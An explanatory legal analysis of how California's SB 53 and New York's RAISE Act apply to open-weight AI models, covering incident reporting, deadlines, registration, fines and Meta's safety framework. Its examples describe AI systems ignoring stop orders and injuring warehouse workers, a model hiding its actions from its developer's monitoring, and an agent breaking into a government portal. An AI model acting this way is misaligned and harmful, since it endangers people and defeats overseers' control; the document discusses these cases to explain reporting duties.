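Once the weights are public, access and copying are seldom unauthorised, because the developer has invited everyone to download them. But someone might lie to get a model released only to vetted users, or steal one that the developer has not released. A criminal might also break into Developer A's account on a hosting site and replace the official file with a sabotaged one. If a clinic downloaded that file and a patient was harmed as a result, Developer A would clearly have to report the incident.

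Modification is harder to classify, because people who download open weights are usually free to change them. If the licence allows any modification for any purpose, nobody who fine-tunes a copy under it is acting without authority, even if they are training it to help poison someone. Developer A's licence allows fine-tuning, but its use policy forbids weapons development. If a man fine-tunes a copy to give better instructions for making a nerve agent, and one person falls ill, it is unclear whether he modified the weights without authority.

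If Developer A permits modifications only for permitted purposes, a user who trains the model for a forbidden use has modified the weights without authorisation. Alternatively, Developer A authorised the modification, and the user broke the rules only by what he did with the result. The words around "modification" favour the second reading, since "access" and "exfiltration" suggest a breach of security rather than a breach of contract. Under the first reading, a developer with a strict use policy would also have to report more injuries than one that allowed everything, which would be odd.

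The wording of the licence could change the answer. If it prohibits removing the model's safeguards, a person who removes them is acting without authority on either view. A developer that includes this clause should expect to report injuries that follow from a breach of it. If only the use policy forbids what happened, the developer can report the injury and say that it is unsure whether the law required a report.

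### Harm from a catastrophic risk

The second kind of incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". It applies most easily to downloaded copies because it does not depend on permission or control. If a terrorist group uses expert-level help from a downloaded copy to release a pathogen that kills 60 people, Developer A must report the incident.

The statutes are less clear about an attack that falls short of the thresholds for catastrophic risk. Suppose the pathogen makes 12 people seriously ill before doctors contain it. On a strict reading, a catastrophic risk has not materialized until more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or the damage exceeds $1 billion. But the statutes refer to "harm resulting from" the risk without repeating those numbers, and the 12 people fell ill from exactly the danger that the definition describes. The strict reading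 fits the word "materialization" better, but it is a poor guide for developers, because a developer following it would wait for more people to fall ill before telling the state, and an outbreak can grow from 12 cases to 60 within days.

### Loss of control

The third kind is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The statutes do not specify whose control must be lost. If only the developer's control counted, the category would make little sense for open weights, because Developer A gives up control of every copy on release day. Every later injury involving the model would qualify if giving up control counts as losing it, and none would if it does not.

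A more sensible test is whether the person running the copy lost control of it. The definition of catastrophic risk supports this reading, because it refers to a model evading the control of "its frontier developer or user". An injury would count if a company's AI agent caused it by continuing to operate machinery after staff told it to stop. An injury wouldn't count under this heading if the user told the agent to hurt someone, because the user was in control throughout.

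Some cases will fall between these two. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm on purpose and it disabled a hospital, that person might have intended it to spread but had no way to stop it. A death at the hospital would then arguably result from a loss of control. If the worm hurt nobody, it could qualify only as a catastrophic risk, which would require an attack without meaningful human oversight to cause more than $1 billion in damage.

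### Deception of the developer

The last kind occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its frontier developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. No injury is required, but deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

This category mostly concerns training, internal use and the developer's own hosted service, where an open-weight developer is in the same position as any other. A copy running on someone else's computer can deceive its user, but the user is not the frontier developer, and Developer A has no controls there for the model to subvert.

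The release of the weights still matters if the developer discovers an earlier incident late. Suppose that in June 2027 Developer A searches its old training records and finds that in January the model hid its actions from the company's monitoring software. Developer A must report the incident if it meets the test for increased risk. By then, thousands of people may be running the model.

### Incidents with other people's versions

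Most serious misuse of an open model is likely to involve a version that someone else has altered. Developer A has to report an incident only if it "pertains to" one of its own frontier models, and neither law defines the scope of that phrase.

One argument against requiring Developer A to report is that the altered version may not count as "its" model. A stranger made that version, chose what to train it on and published it under another name. When they specify which releases need a transparency report, both laws distinguish an existing model from a "substantially modified version", so the altered version could be treated as a different model that belongs to somebody else. Developer A may also know nothing about the training that made it dangerous.

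There are also arguments that the original developer must report incidents involving fine-tuned copies. "Pertaining to" is a broad phrase, and a fine-tuned copy usually retains almost everything the original model learned. The statutes also list modification of a model's weights as one way for an incident to happen, which would be strange if a modified model never counted as the developer's. New York's act lets a large developer argue that another person was responsible for the harm, so the legislature evidently expected these cases to involve other people's conduct. And if the original developer has no duty to report, usually nobody does, because a small company that fine-tunes a downloaded model is very probably not a frontier developer.

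The arguments for reporting are stronger when the original model's abilities contributed to the harm, and weaker the less of the original model remains in the copy. The table gives the likely answer for each kind of copy, though no court or regulator has confirmed these answers.

| What the other person was running | Does the incident pertain to Developer A's model? |
|---|---|
| An exact copy | Yes |
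| A compressed copy | Almost certainly, because it is meant to behave like the original |
| A fine-tuned copy with its refusals removed | Probably |
| A merger of its weights with another company's | Unclear |
| A separate model trained on its outputs | Probably not, because it contains none of Developer A's weights |

### The deadlines

California and New York set different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. AGORA's copy of SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The New York State Senate's print of the RAISE Act gives the developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

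New York's wording prevents a developer from delaying the report by delaying its conclusion that an incident has occurred. The National Law Review advises companies to consider, while still investigating, whether they already have a reasonable belief that one has occurred, rather than assume they can wait for final confirmation. SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so a developer could argue that California's reporting period starts only when it is sure. That argument would be of little use to a company that reports to both states, because its New York filing would show what it already believed.

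Both laws require a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if it finds that an incident has put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. That authority could be the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction where the danger is, which for a downloaded copy might be in another country. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), citing DIGIT's official page, says this warning does not replace New York's 72-hour report. California's text is less clear on this point, so it is safer to make both reports there too.

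Read literally, the 24-hour rule applies only when an "incident" poses the danger, and most kinds of incident require somebody to have been hurt already. Suppose a researcher sends Developer A evidence that a group is using its model to prepare an attack next week. There may be no incident yet, and so no legal duty under either act to warn anyone, though the company should obviously still call the police.

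### Discovering an incident without logs

A company that runs its own model can search its records for an incident, although this can be slow. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-statistics portal in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing 50 petabytes of data, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Developer A has no such records for copies on other people's machines. It will usually learn of an incident from a user, a researcher, a hosting site, the police or a journalist.

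A message from any of these people can start the reporting period if it is detailed and credible enough, because neither law requires the information to come from the developer's own systems. The developer needs reason to believe that the harm happened, that a model caused or contributed to it in one of the listed ways, and that the model was its own or derived from its own. An anonymous post saying that "an AI" helped a poisoner is weak evidence for all three. A news report in which police name Developer A's model and describe what it did probably supports all three. A researcher's logs, with a checksum that matches the official file, would be stronger evidence.

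A developer should investigate a weak report even if it doesn't trigger the reporting deadline. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters in October that the company contacts an affected organisation once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. Waiting until then may be too late under New York's law, because a developer can reasonably believe that an incident has occurred before it is confident of it.

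New York's act refers to "learning facts" and doesn't mention facts the developer should have known, so an email that nobody has opened may not start the 72-hour reporting period. But a company that left its contact address unattended could not rely on a court to accept that argument. Courts also commonly treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, so a message that a support worker reads on Friday evening may start the period even if the safety team doesn't see it until Monday.

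The National Law Review recommends recording when the company learned the relevant facts, who assessed them and when it decided whether to report. It adds that a wrong answer, a malfunction or a complaint is not automatically an incident. An open-weight developer will hear about many of these, and a one-line note on why each serious complaint did not qualify would be useful evidence later.

### A worked example

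On 8 May 2027, a warehouse company in Ohio is using an AI agent to direct its robots. The agent runs on a version of Developer A's model that a stranger fine-tuned and posted online. Staff order it to stop, but it keeps the robots moving, and two workers suffer broken bones. At 09:00 on 10 May, the warehouse's engineers send Developer A their logs and the name of the version they were using. The same version is still running at two other warehouses.

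| Date and time | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | The robots injure two workers | No clock starts, because Developer A doesn't know |
| 9 May, 18:00 | An employee of Developer A sees a post about "warehouse robots going mad", which names no model | Too vague to start a clock |
| 10 May, 09:00 | The warehouse's logs arrive and an employee reads them | All three clocks start |
| 11 May, 09:00 | Deadline for warning a suitable authority | Applies because people at the other warehouses are in imminent danger |
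| 13 May, 09:00 | Deadline for New York's report | 72 hours after the logs arrived |
| 25 May | Deadline for California's report | 15 days after 10 May |
| 2 June | Developer A finds that a fault in the warehouse's own software caused the accident | It may file amended reports |

Developer A could say that this was someone else's version of the model and that the incident did not pertain to its own. It would have to decide within three days, with little evidence, and a large developer that decided wrongly could face a fine. Reporting the incident and stating its doubts is much safer. It should also word the report carefully, because early explanations of an accident are often mistaken, as the entry for 2 June shows.

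Both laws list the same four items for the reporting form. Developer A could complete them like this:

| Item | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Date of the incident | 8 May 2027. We received evidence of it at 09:00 on 10 May. |
| Why it qualifies | It appears to involve loss of control of a frontier model causing bodily injury. We are reporting it although another party modified the model, and we have not concluded that the law requires a report. |
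| Short and plain description | A warehouse company used a modified version of our publicly released model to direct robots. Its logs suggest that the robots kept moving after staff ordered them to stop. Two workers suffered broken bones. We have not confirmed the cause. We did not make this version, and we cannot switch it off. |
| Associated with internal use? | No. Another company ran the model on its own computers. |

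The last answer is "no" because the question is about the developer's own use. It would be "yes" if the accident had happened in Developer A's own warehouse.

### What a developer doesn't have to do

Neither law requires a developer to recall a model after an incident, issue a corrected version or monitor what other people do with their copies. The reporting sections do not require it to warn users or hosting sites, investigate the cause or publish anything. Amending the report is also optional. A large developer may still have to do some of these things if it promised them in its framework, and it must not mislead the public about the risk when it comments on the incident.

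In the warehouse case, Developer A could voluntarily ask the hosting site to take down the altered version, publish a warning that names it, and contact the two other warehouses directly. It could also test whether its original model behaves the same way. However, some people who had already downloaded the altered version might never see the warning.

Some proposals would add to these duties. GovAI's brief recommends mandatory reports of near misses, independent investigation of the most serious incidents, rules on what data developers must preserve, and plans to fix whatever went wrong. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. That would have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, but Developer A would still learn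 nothing from it about copies outside the company. Near-miss reporting would make more difference for open weights, because outsiders could alert a developer to a dangerous version, and the developer would have to pass the warning on before anyone was hurt.

New York could do part of this without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lists information from after a critical safety incident as an example of what DIGIT may add to the reporting duties.

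### Where reports go

In California, developers report incidents through a secure portal run by the Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES. The California Department of Technology also directs them there. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* says that developers and members of the public can use the portal confidentially. The page repeats parts of the law but does not explain what counts as discovering an incident or how to treat an altered copy of a model.

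New York opened its RAISE Portal on 10 November 2026. It requires a login, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), so a developer should arrange access before it has an incident to report. This applies particularly to smaller frontier developers, which do not have to register with the state but must still meet the 72-hour deadline. According to Infobae and the National Law Review, DIGIT's guidance explains the deadlines and allows amended reports. Neither account mentions open weights.

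Anyone can report a suspected incident to either state. This matters more for open models than for closed ones, because the warehouse, the hospital or the hosting site will often know about an incident before the developer does. But none of them has to report it. Each office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and neither law requires the office to tell the developer about the reports it receives. DIGIT could hold a report for months while Developer A, unaware of the incident, had no duty to file its own.

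Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should extend along the whole chain of companies that deploy a model, because the original developer has difficulty observing incidents once the weights are open. Their summary of the RAISE Act includes audits and other features of a version that New York later replaced, but this criticism applies equally to the current act. Requiring every user to report would be excessive, but a duty limited to hosting sites and businesses that learn of a death or injury would fill much of the gap in reporting.

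### Who can read them

Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the office that receives them may share them within government. In California, OES or the attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security. New York's office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, the official who can sue the developer. Neither law expressly protects a developer from penalties because it filed a report. GovAI recommends piloting such protection to encourage companies to report early and candidly.

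Confidentiality also does not bind the person who told the developer about the incident, so the injured workers can talk to the press on the day Developer A files its report.

Official figures on incidents should begin to appear in 2027, when California publishes its first anonymised summary. Anonymity may be hard to preserve for open models because very few companies have released weights above the compute threshold. A summary that mentioned "a downloadable model" might identify the developer.

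### Smaller models and federal rules

Developers don't have to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold, though SB 53, unlike the RAISE Act, encourages frontier developers to do so. If Developer A's small distilled model contributed to a death, the company could report it to California voluntarily. SB 53's encouragement doesn't cover a company that makes only small models, because it isn't a frontier developer, but it could try reporting through the channel for the public.

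A developer may eventually be able to follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state ones. Each state's office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and it is meant to address catastrophic risk. The developer would have to tell the office that it intended to follow the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard would then violate state law. New York would also require the developer to send it copies of the federal reports at the same time as it filed them.

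Federal officials have begun work on an incident-reporting process that might qualify as an alternative to state reporting. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Voluntary advice can qualify, since the laws mention guidance documents, but its reporting standards would have to be as strict as the states' own. Until a state designates a federal alternative, Developer A must meet that state's deadlines, even if it has also reported the incident to the federal government.

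## New York registration, and penalties in both states

Developer A should already be registered with New York before it has an incident to report there. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in New York state" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. SB 53 doesn't require registration, and New York doesn't require it of smaller frontier developers.

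The statement is mostly about who owns and runs the company. The codified section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), lists these contents:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its main owners;
- three contacts, in order of priority, for questions from the state.

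A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one must name only holders of 50 percent or more. A start-up might therefore have to list a dozen investors, while a public company with no such shareholder lists nobody. DIGIT can ask for further information, but the statute's list of required information doesn't include the developer's models, their training compute or whether their weights are public.

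New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and according to the National Law Review, the Department of Financial Services has told large developers operating in the state to register by 1 January 2027. Each company must also confirm that the person filing is authorized to act for it. Developer A trained its model outside New York, so on a literal reading it might not need a statement until New Yorkers can download the weights on 1 March. It would gain almost nothing by waiting, and if it already sells another frontier model in New York, it must file by 1 January.

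A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the information changes materially. Releasing weights under a licence shouldn't trigger a renewal, because it doesn't transfer ownership of the model. The developer would probably need to renew after a funding round that gives a new investor 6 percent of a private company.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The list will help outsiders identify large frontier developers, because a company that files has accepted that it is one, and neither law requires it to publish the training compute that would prove it. The list won't show which of a company's models are above the threshold. A company's absence from the list is weaker evidence of its status, since it may be below the threshold or may have failed to register.

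The department's guidance also sets the deadline for internal-use summaries at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so a summary covering January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

### The assessment, and the cost of not registering

Large frontier developers split the cost of administering the act in "pro rata shares", but the statute doesn't specify whether those shares are equal or based on revenue or something else. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the act. If the department split that amount equally among ten developers, each would pay $1.04 million. Shares based on revenue would be larger for a company that gives its model away and earns its money from phones or advertising.

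If a developer fails to file, or files false information and doesn't correct it, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after giving notice and holding a hearing. It can also recover any assessment the developer owes. Developer A would owe up to $59,000 if it went all of January and February 2027 without filing, and $365,000 for a full year. These are small sums for a company with revenue above $500 million. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers.

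The attorney general might also be able to seek a much larger fine, of up to $1 million. That fine applies when a large developer fails to "transmit a compliant document" that the act requires, and a disclosure statement is arguably such a document. Under section 1428, its penalties are in addition to any others under the act. But the daily penalty applies specifically to missing statements, and a developer could argue that the legislature meant it to be the usual punishment.

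### Weights that are already in New York

If a company released a frontier model's weights in June 2026 and still offers the official download on 1 January 2027, when thousands of New Yorkers are running copies, it very probably needs a disclosure statement. It is still making the model available, and section 1428, unlike the duty to publish a transparency report, isn't limited to "new" models.

It is less clear whether the company must register if it removed the download in December, because the act doesn't define "operate". In ordinary English the person who runs a model operates it, so the New Yorkers, not the company, would be operating their copies. Section 1425, which sets the act's scope, covers models "operating" in the state, whoever runs them, so the company would still have to report an incident involving one of those copies. But section 1428 restricts only what the developer itself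 does. If the company has no other frontier model in New York, it has a good argument that it needn't register.

The state could reply that the company is still making the weights available because the licence allows people to copy and share them. That reading stretches the words, since the company no longer supplies anything and many open licences don't let it withdraw the permission. The company would also have to pay New York's assessments for as long as anyone kept sharing its model.

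Few companies are likely to be in this position, because a large developer will usually offer a newer model. DIGIT could settle the question by defining "operate" in a rule. The National Law Review's account of the department's current guidance does not include a definition.

### Fines

Both states penalize developers for the same four violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow their own frameworks.

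| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek it | The attorney general only | The attorney general |
| Who can be fined | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Failure to register | No duty to register | $1,000 a day and any unpaid assessment, imposed by DIGIT |

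In both states, the size of the fine depends on the severity of the violation. New York's maximums were ten times higher in the bill its legislature passed in June 2025.

Neither law defines what counts as a single violation. The fines are for failures by the developer, so a missing report should count as one violation, however many people download the model. In New York, a late report is probably also one violation, no matter how many days late it is, because the legislature set a daily penalty for registration but not for reports.

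One mistake can still lead to two violations. Suppose Developer A's framework promises a test on a retrained version before every open release, but the company skips the test and then states in its transparency report that it followed the framework. It has broken the framework and made a false statement, so it could owe California up to $2 million. New York could seek $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for the second, bringing the total for both states to $6 million, or 0.3 percent of Developer A's 2026 revenue. The text of New York's act also supports reading a "subsequent" violation as one that comes after a court has already found a violation, in which case New York's maximum would be $2 million.

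Fines of this size are unlikely to stop a large company from releasing a model. A lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent, because the attorney general could demand the company's test records and the case would be public.

#### Smaller developers

New York's penalty clause, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), applies to all four failures only when they are by "a large frontier developer". California's clause has the same limit, so a smaller laboratory that neglects its duties escapes these fines in both states. This gap matters more for open-weight models, because a small laboratory's model can spread as widely as a large laboratory's and can't be withdrawn.

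A smaller developer could still face action under other laws, which New York's act leaves in place. If the developer falsely claimed to have tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, either state's attorney general could try to pursue the claim as deceptive marketing. California's unfair competition law also lets public prosecutors sue over business practices that break other laws, so they might use it against a smaller developer that published no report. The developer would argue that the legislature chose to fine only large developers, and a court might well agree.

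New York's RAISE Act doesn't let private individuals sue over a breach. Someone injured by a downloaded model could still bring an ordinary claim, such as negligence.

### Foreign developers

Several leading open-weight developers are in China, and Mistral is in France. Most of their models are below the compute threshold, so how to enforce the laws against these developers is largely a question about future releases.

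Neither law exempts foreign companies. New York's definition of a person covers companies of every kind, including those in which a government owns shares. The definition ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a foreign government agency that trained its own model would probably fall outside the act. If a foreign developer with worldwide revenue of $3 billion posted a frontier model that New Yorkers could download, New York would require it to produce a framework, a transparency report and a disclosure statement naming its owners.

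Making a foreign company comply would be harder, because an American court can generally rule against one only if it has enough contact with the state. A file that anyone in the world can download is weak evidence of such contact. The case would be stronger if the company sold API access to customers in New York, signed licences with businesses there or kept an office in the state.

Even after winning its case, the state would have to collect the fine. It could seize bank accounts or other property the developer owned in the United States. If the developer had none there, the state would have to ask a court in the developer's own country, and courts commonly refuse to enforce another government's fines. An American sister company might have assets, but neither law makes one affiliate pay another's fine, and affiliates matter in these laws only for counting revenue.

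The states also can't easily put pressure on a developer with no American presence through the American sites that host its weights. Neither law requires a host to remove a model whose developer hasn't registered or published a report. A business choosing a model could check New York's public list, which may be the main practical effect on such a developer.

### Enforcement so far

No action under SB 53 against an open-weight developer is publicly known, which is unsurprising given how few open-weight models are above the threshold. New York can't bring a case under the RAISE Act until January 2027.

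The closest thing to a test of California's law concerns a closed model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with SB 53. No fine is known to have followed.

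If a promise in a framework has two reasonable meanings, as in this dispute, the attorney general will struggle to prove a breach. From 2027, New York's requirement to describe each matter "in detail" will make it riskier for a developer to exploit this by keeping its promises vague. An open-weight developer has more reason to remove ambiguity before releasing a model, because it can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

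New York has been preparing to enforce its act. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to investigators across her office, as PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* reports. Ten days later, the unit was still hiring lawyers, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). DIGIT is also new, and Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, only in September, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports.

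On 17 September, James also urged people who work in AI to report dangerous or possibly illegal conduct (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can do so through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. An insider may be the only person able to tell her that a model's training compute was above the threshold, or that the developer skipped a test it had promised. But the RAISE Act itself no longer protects whistleblowers from retaliation.

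Open weights also make independent testing easier. In November Governor Hochul launched a state research centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies make public. That includes the weights of an open-weight model, so the centre could retrain a copy to remove its refusals and compare the result with the developer's report. It would need the developer's permission to do this with a closed model.

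So far, state attorneys general have mostly used general consumer-protection laws against AI companies. Legal 500 cites lawsuits over harmful chatbot conversations, as well as cases, either filed or under consideration, over AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites. Attorneys general will still be able to use those laws in 2027, including for models too small to be covered by SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

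### Federal pre-emption

Federal law had not displaced either state's law by early December 2026. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with that goal, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The order also threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do it.

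The order set up a task force in the Department of Justice to bring the court cases. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* gives the two main grounds for them as interstate commerce and the First Amendment. The interstate commerce argument is that one state is in effect regulating business across the country. This argument has some force for open releases, because a developer can't publish weights worldwide and keep every copy out of New York. But both laws mainly require the developer to publish documents, and it can use nearly the same ones in both states.

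The First Amendment argument against these laws is that they force companies to speak. Courts tend to accept rules that make a business disclose plain facts about its product, such as a release date, but they may look more closely at a requirement to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk. A developer that gives its weights away might add that it isn't selling anything, so the more lenient standard for laws regulating commercial speech shouldn't apply. That argument would be difficult for a company that also sells access to the same model. No court is known to have blocked either law on these grounds.

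Congress has not passed a law that overrides the state laws. Crowell & Moring reported in late November that the new congressional majorities were promising federal legislation on AI. Such a law could replace the state rules, or set a minimum and let states go further. The firm said the California and New York laws, together with a similar one in Illinois, had created a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. Illinois's law takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits, according to Infobae.

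The federal government's voluntary process for reviewing new frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). That exemption does not affect state law, so an American company could owe both states a transparency report on an open-weight model that federal reviewers never examine.

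## What Meta has published

Meta released the weights of its Llama models for several years. In April 2026 it started a new model family with Muse Spark, which people could at first use only through Meta's own services. It then released the weights of the small Muse Glimmer in August and the much larger Muse Spark Open in October. A single safety framework covers Meta's open and closed releases.

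### Meta's status under the laws

Meta's revenue is many times the $500 million threshold, so whether it is a large frontier developer depends on how much computing power it has used to train a model. Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick are both below the compute threshold, so they don't settle the question. For Muse Spark, Meta claimed that it could match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (Fortune, 2026). That doesn't show how much compute Muse Spark took to train, because Meta may have used the savings to make the model more capable.

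Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. By the usual estimate, Meta would have needed about 400 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold, far more than open-weight developers usually report. Reinforcement learning could have added a lot of compute, but the model is probably still below the threshold. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the same model as the closed Muse Spark 1.2, so if the two are the same size, Muse Spark 1.2 is probably below the threshold too.

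Meta also has a stronger line of closed models called Muse Wonder, according to the news site Arab48. If any of those models is above the threshold, Meta is a large frontier developer. New York's public list of registered developers may show in 2027 whether Meta qualifies.

### Two versions of the framework

Meta published its first framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, on 3 February 2025, before SB 53 became law. It covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Frontier AI Risk Framework Scope*. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. Meta doesn't mention SB 53 in it, but some of the wording is very close to the statute's. For example, its definition of "Frontier AI" includes any model trained with at least 10^26 "integer or floating point operations", counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

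The change log at the end of version 2 shows what Meta does at each level of risk:

| Risk level | 2025 version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Meta also changed the main test for the two upper levels. In 2025 it asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, meaning the model would be the essential, controlling factor. It now asks whether the model could "substantially contribute", meaning it would be a material factor. The new test covers more models, but Meta may release a covered model if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower. Meta still uses the old test in one part of the Critical level, for a model that would uniquely enable an attack and whose risk Meta can't reduce in the planned form of release.

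The change log lists loss of control, incident response and internal-use reporting as additions, and SB 53 requires a framework to cover all three. If Meta was already a large frontier developer on 1 January 2026, its 2025 framework probably fell short of the law for about three months, unless Meta covered them in another document.

Meta met SB 53's 30-day deadline for justifying a material change by publishing *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) on 8 April. The post's general reason for the change is that safety work must keep pace with more capable models, and it links the new section on loss of control to models' greater autonomy. But neither the post nor the change log explains why Meta relaxed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the post's description of the new version as "more rigorous" does little to justify it.

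The statute doesn't specify how detailed a justification must be, so the post may be enough. Version 2 sets a slightly higher standard because Meta promises in it to record the justification for each update in the change log. The log for April lists the changes but gives almost no reasons for them.

### What Meta must do before releasing weights

Meta first tests a model without its safeguards and assigns it a risk level. It then tests whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for the planned release. These tests consider attackers who can only send prompts to the model and, if the model is open-weight, attackers who can train it further. If Meta is considering releasing the weights, it promises to train the model in the dangerous subject itself, to estimate how capable anyone could make it. Neither law expressly requires this.

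Under Meta's cybersecurity rules, the planned release can change the result. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking exercises. If the success rate is below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates the model as moderate risk or lower. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model High and can't release it until Meta has run harder tests. The model would confirm the High rating if, for example, it broke into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

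Suppose a model scores 60 percent in every category as Meta trained it, and 80 percent in one category after extra training in hacking. Meta could offer the model through an ordinary API without running the harder tests, but would have to run them before releasing the weights.

The biology rules fit open weights less well. In Meta's example of an acceptable result, a model refuses or answers safely at least 80 percent of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. The minimum is 40 percent when testers use tricks to get around the refusals. These figures are weak evidence of how an open-weight model will behave after release, because anyone can train away its refusals.

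Meta's general rule is stricter, because it requires safeguards to withstand the attacks that are realistic for the type of release, which for open weights include retraining. No known safeguard reliably survives retraining, so a strict reading of the rule would stop Meta from openly releasing any model that it rates High before safeguards are applied. "Deploy with mitigations" would then mean nearly the same as the old "Do not release". If Meta relied on the refusal scores alone, the change would loosen its policy.

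Version 2 sets no threshold for some of the risks in the legal definition of catastrophic risk. Meta lists radiological and nuclear weapons as an emerging area because, it says, the main obstacle for an attacker is getting the materials. It puts physical autonomy, such as a model directing a swarm of drones to injure people, in the same category. Meta explains its approach to these risks, which may satisfy California's law, but New York's stricter wording will be harder to meet.

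### Risks that appear after release

Meta promises to update its report on a model promptly if circumstances materially change its earlier risk assessment. Its examples include a major incident and a move from closed deployment to open release. Meta doesn't say what it would do if outsiders showed that an open-weight model was more dangerous than the company had thought. Meta could stop offering the official download and warn users, but version 2 doesn't commit it to either.

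On cybersecurity, Meta says it will monitor for malicious use "across our products", which excludes copies on other people's computers. On biology, it says it will keep monitoring how well its safeguards work after deployment, with no such limit. It also says that if a model reaches one of its operational thresholds, "mitigations would be required throughout the model lifecycle". The last two promises are harder to keep, and Meta should limit them to models and services it controls.

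### Version 2 against SB 53's ten matters

The table gives a short quotation from version 2 on each matter that the law requires a framework to describe.

| Matter | Meta's wording | How well it covers the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | "in line with best practices" | Thin. Meta names no national or international standard that it follows. |
| Capability thresholds | "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario" | Detailed for three fields, but with the gaps on nuclear weapons and physical autonomy |
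| Mitigations | "only if sufficient mitigations are defined, implemented and validated" | Covered, though the numerical examples suit closed models better |
| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | "We assess residual risk before deployment" | Covered. Meta's definition of deployment includes internal use. |
| Third-party assessment | "Where appropriate, we work with external experts" | Covered loosely. Meta decides when it is appropriate. |
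| Updates and substantial modifications | "review it at least annually" | Covered, but without a figure for how much extra computing counts as substantial |
| Security of unreleased weights | "protect model weights from exfiltration or tampering" | Covered in general terms |
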